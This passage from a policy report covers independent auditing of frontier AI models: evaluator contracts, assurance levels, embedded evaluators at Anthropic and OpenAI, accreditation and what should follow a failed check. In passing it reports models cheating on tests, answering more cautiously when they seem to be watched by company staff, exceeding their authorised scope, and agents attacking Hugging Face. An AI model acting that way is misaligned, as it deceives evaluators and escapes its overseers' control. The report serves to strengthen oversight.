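| California SB 813 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | No; hiring a verifier is optional | A verifier can lose its state approval |
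| New York RAISE Act | Duties start 1 January 2027 | Indirect, through the developer's framework and reports | No; the state's testing programme is separate and has only public access | $1 million, then $3 million for a later violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed; under revision | Yes, for large developers | Partial: audits and licensed verifiers, but no rule that they recheck scores | $1 million per violation per day |
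| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | No legal duty | No legal duty; companies promise an external auditor | None |
| US advertising law | In force | No | Partial: the seller needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim | Usually an order for a first offence; damages if a rival wins in court |
| British law | No statute for frontier models | No | No, but misleading consumers is illegal | 10% of worldwide turnover under consumer law |

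## Making outside checks independent and giving them consequences

No law yet requires anyone to recheck a developer's scores, so most outside checks are done under private contracts. The contract determines who picks and pays the evaluator, how long the tests last, what the evaluator can see and what it may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate these terms.

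### What the contract decides

Brundage and colleagues point out that even an evaluator paid a fixed fee may be lenient to win future work or keep its access. Many evaluators are also small, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), so losing one client could hurt them badly.

Refusing developers' money makes an evaluator only partly independent. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

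A short test period is less of a problem if the evaluator already has its tests ready, but good tests are expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten could cost $500,000 to $1 million.

Confidentiality is harder to judge from outside, because readers don't know what is missing. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. OpenAI evidently did not insist on a flattering post, since it still contained awkward findings about cheating, but readers had to trust that nothing important was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk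 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handled this better by stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

Evaluators and developers also know each other. METR works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and has disclosed that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. This makes friendships hard to ban, but shareholdings are easier to restrict. If an unfavourable report cuts a company's value by 5%, an evaluator with $1 million of its stock loses $50,000. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors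 from holding any direct stake and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs, because banning all shareholders might leave too few experts.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently assessed" could mean a few days of sending questions to a model or years of access to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit supports. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column applies their access lists to contamination.

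| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Confidence it supports | Can the auditor search the training data for test items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of the model; some internal information | No glaring problems in the system tested, if the company's statements are true | No; the company only makes statements about training |
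| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Token probabilities, sample logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | No negligence or cherry-picked results in the areas examined, if the company is not deceiving the auditor | Not listed, but token probabilities allow indirect tests |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Models' internal workings, internal communications, authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, barring extremely sophisticated deception | Probably, under the general authority |
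| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | The conclusion should hold even if the company tries to cheat | Yes, explicitly |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work from a larger audit industry, but it is open about what each level would miss. SecureBio had four days with Astra, well short of the few weeks typical of even AAL-1.

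The levels would give uneven protection against a wrong score. In the invented hacking test, a ten-minute limit produced 11 solved tasks instead of 26. An AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests and might get a higher score without learning why the company's was low. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to confirm that staff ran them as described. If it repeats eight of 40, it has a 20% chance of including the faulty one. Even then, it could repeat the test with the same ten-minute limit and get the same 11. To find the fault, the auditor has to judge whether the limit was sensible.

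The levels are also poorly suited to checking for contamination. An explicit right to inspect training data appears only at AAL-4, along with checks for tampered hardware, yet a developer could let an auditor run one search for test questions without giving any other access. The benchmark's owner would still have to trust the auditor with the questions. Software may eventually help with this. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute of evaluations on protected hardware, in which each side keeps its secrets from the other. This approach has so far worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

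### Embedded evaluators after September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like its own risk staff's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator inside the company can watch training and talk to the people running it, so in principle they could notice a faulty test before anyone relied on the score.

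Six days later, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should take over in the long term.

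On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The conditions say that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition, because it also works with Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has a reason to want customers to trust Anthropic's models.

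METR, which started work in October, has no such business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that the agency had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic then became more open in negotiations.

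Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier, which includes METR, has the most access and similar publication rights.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The most detailed public terms are those for METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

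| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | METR has asked for private interviews | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
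| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's terms are much better than those METR accepted in June, when OpenAI had to approve the whole text, but they have a serious weakness. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo says it can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned a ten-minute limit on a test, Apollo couldn't publish that until it found the limit in the records or OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI can fairly object to unchecked hearsay, but if it refuses to confirm a statement,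 Apollo can at least report the refusal.

Critics doubt that this is the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

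These outside checks are also narrow. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to a public check. Transluce comes nearest to checking the tests themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. A second review, planned for early 2027, should include information on how test results affect releases. Neither review covers the coding and science scores that OpenAI advertises.

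### Standards, accreditation and pooled money

A common standard would spare evaluators from negotiating every condition alone. AEF-1, published by the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions and asks evaluators to disclose how they worked and any conflicts of interest. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also bars payment that depends on results. SecureBio disclosed its short test of Astra under this standard, but the standard gave it no way to get more time. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, also works for the evaluator Transluce, so evaluators are largely setting their own rules.

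With accreditation, an outside body decides which assessment firms are competent and can withdraw approval from those that do bad work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House Accord leaves a large gap by calling for independent assessments without defining who is qualified or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs an assessment firm that would benefit from such rules, but she is persuasive that a firm that helped design a company's safety controls should not then certify that they work.

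Accreditation still lets a developer choose the most lenient firm on the list. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit select the evaluators instead and pay them from a common fund that it would run. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time of the proposal, that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, enough for at most ten to 50 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. Money is not the main obstacle, since Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity.

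The fund would need safeguards of its own. Koivula and Tlaie suggest seeding it through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which could leave the companies with influence over the nonprofit. The companies would also still control access to their models. If the fund chose METR to examine a model, the developer could refuse to give METR access.

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains | Position in December 2026 |
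|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Hidden conditions and conflicts | No power to enforce the conditions | Several evaluators have adopted it |
| Accreditation | Incompetent or compromised evaluators | The developer can choose a lenient one | California must set criteria by 2028 |
| Pooled fund | The developer chooses and pays its checker | The developer still controls access | A proposal |
| State funding | Dependence on companies' fees | Dependence on politicians and annual budgets | Britain and the US fund their own testing bodies |
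| Embedded evaluators | Too little time and information | The company sets the scope; evaluators may become too friendly | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |

These arrangements complement each other. A fund that could choose only accredited evaluators, and a law that gave those evaluators access, would deal with most of the problems in the right-hand column, but not with the quality of the tests.

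### Lessons from financial audit

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Koivula and Tlaie recount that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen had what AI evaluators usually ask for, including access to the records and the right to withhold its approval, but it was not independent of Enron.

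In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for audits of listed companies, register the firms that do them, inspect their work and punish firms for bad audits. The act also stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and required audit firms to rotate the lead partner on each audit. A company's independent directors, rather than its managers, hire the auditor. Listed companies and brokers fund the oversight board through fees, but each company still pays its own auditor.

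AI regulators could copy most of this. Under similar rules, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling its products. An inspector could reopen an evaluator's old files to check whether it had read the transcripts. Pooling money for oversight also seems easier than pooling it for every audit. But Koivula and Tlaie note that research still finds bias towards management when auditors have a financial incentive to please it, so copying the rules would reduce the problem but not end it.

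The comparison with financial auditing fails on measurement. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding when a sale counts as revenue. Two competent auditors may disagree about a difficult contract, but their totals rarely differ twentyfold, as METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol did. There is no accepted rule for how to count cheating in such a test. Financial auditors can also ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company has, whereas AI auditors have no outside record of how often a developer ran a test and must rely on the developer's own logs.

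Accountants also call an error material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decision, and they use rules of thumb such as a percentage of profit to judge this. Brundage and colleagues find no agreement in AI on how large a change should trigger a new audit. A fixed percentage would not work for tests of dangerous capabilities. If safeguards are required at 20 solved tasks, correcting a score from 19 to 21 means they are now required, while correcting it from 11 to 13 does not affect the decision. An auditor therefore needs to know which decision depends on the score before judging which errors matter.

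Annual reports would also be too slow. Financial accounts cover a year that has ended, but a developer can change a model's tools or safeguards the day after an audit, and the findings may then no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues propose approvals that specify the model version and settings they cover and lapse when something important changes.

### Capture, security and delay

Outside assessment can also be expensive and achieve little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An AI developer could likewise pass an annual audit that did not cover its most dangerous model.

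Evaluators embedded in a company may become reluctant to criticise the staff they work with. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who join the staff for drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Rotating the evaluators would help, but a new team needs time to learn how the company works. It would probably be best to replace a few people at a time and have someone who is not embedded review the findings.

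Working inside the company doesn't guarantee useful evidence either, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Chiodo thinks that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Working as insiders may even affect evaluators' results. In August, Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The average effect was small, but a test run from an employee's account could make a model look slightly safer than it is.

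Developers have reasonable concerns too. Anthropic explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* supports outside assessments that are secure and suited to their purpose, but only "in appropriate contexts", which gives companies wide discretion to rule them out.

Security more often justifies controlling how evaluators see evidence than hiding it from them. In company mergers, small teams examine confidential files in isolated rooms and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar rooms for AI auditors, with quick mediation when auditors and developers disagree about access. A mediator could also read disputed redactions. Without one, if a developer calls a passage a trade secret and the evaluator objects,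 the public cannot tell who is right.

Delay costs money and postpones any benefits of the new model. If the evaluator starts only when the model is finished, twenty business days of evaluation take up about a quarter of the 110 days between major releases. Evaluators could do much of the work earlier by checking the harness and test questions during training, and would then need the last weeks mainly to test the final version. A $1 million audit that a giant company would hardly notice could keep a startup out of the market. Desai therefore wants requirements that match the risk. A startup whose model only sorts invoices shouldn't need AAL-2.

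### What should follow a failed check

An evaluator can have all the rights described so far and still report a problem that nobody acts on. The response should depend on what is wrong and who relied on the result.

| Finding | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| A wrong detail that does not affect the conclusion | Correct the record, with the date and the reason |
| Broken tasks, leaked answers or cheating | Rescore without them and publish the old and new scores together |
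| A result that no longer supports a claim made to buyers, investors or regulators | Withdraw the claim and tell the people who relied on it |
| A danger test that is too low or that nobody can verify | Treat the model as over the threshold and add safeguards until a sound test shows otherwise |
| Dangerous behaviour that the safeguards do not control | Halt the release, and any internal use that carries the same risk |

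Suppose an outside evaluator allows an hour per attempt in the hacking test, and the model solves 26 tasks instead of 11. The developer should publish both scores, explain the time limit and repeat any other tests that used the same harness. Since 26 is above the threshold of 20, the developer should also add the safeguards its rules require. If the model is already on sale, the developer should restrict its hacking-related functions until those safeguards are in place.

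When companies correct a result, they tend not to notify the people who relied on it. Correcting a web page does little to help an insurer who has already downloaded the old system card. Financial auditing has a better practice. If an auditor discovers that a report it has issued was wrong, American standards expect it to ensure that people still relying on the report find out, even if the client refuses to tell them. An AI evaluator bound by strict confidentiality could not warn people this way.

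Evaluators make mistakes, and a false alarm could delay a harmless model. The developer should have a short, fixed period to correct factual errors and could ask a second evaluator to repeat the disputed test. For severe risks, the safeguards should stay in place until the dispute is settled, because otherwise the developer would gain by prolonging it.

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised. Giving up a flagship release is costly, so this is good evidence that OpenAI's testing was more than a formality.

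But OpenAI ran the tests itself, interpreted the results and decided what to do, after a summer in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face and politicians were watching closely. The case doesn't show what the company would do if an outsider brought it the same result when there was less scrutiny and a rival was about to launch. Employees may also still be able to use a model after its public release is shelved. Lawsuits can impose consequences from outside, but usually after the harm. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

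### Terms to demand

A regulator could make these terms a condition of accepting an assessment, and a large buyer could put them in a purchase contract:

- **Selection:** The regulator, the buyer or an independent fund chooses the evaluator. The developer can object only by showing a conflict of interest or a lack of competence.
- **Money and staff:** The fee is the same whatever the result. The evaluator has no other significant business with the developer, its lead staff own no shares in it, and they wait a fixed period before taking a job there.
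- **Time:** The evaluator gets at least 20 business days, counted from the day its access works. If the developer changes the model, the evaluator gets time to repeat the affected tests.
- **Evidence:** The evaluator can see the transcripts, settings and full list of runs, and can have the training data searched for test items. It reports any refusal and does not treat the missing evidence as favourable.
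- **Interviews:** The evaluator can speak to staff in private, and the developer may not punish them for answering.
- **Publication:** The developer can correct facts and request redactions for security, privacy or genuine trade secrets, but cannot veto the report. The evaluator marks each redaction and states whether it affects the conclusion.
- **Expiry:** The report names the version, harness and safeguards it covers, and lapses when any of them changes enough to affect the conclusion.
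- **Consequences:** The developer agrees before testing which findings require a new score, added safeguards or a halt. It notifies everyone who received the original result within five business days of confirming a serious error.

A hospital buying a few hundred subscriptions won't persuade OpenAI to include a search of its training data in the contract. The hospital can still ask for the evaluator's full report, a promise to notify it if the result changes, and the right to cancel if the developer withdraws a claim that led to the purchase. A government buying for its whole civil service has enough bargaining power to ask for the training-data search as well.
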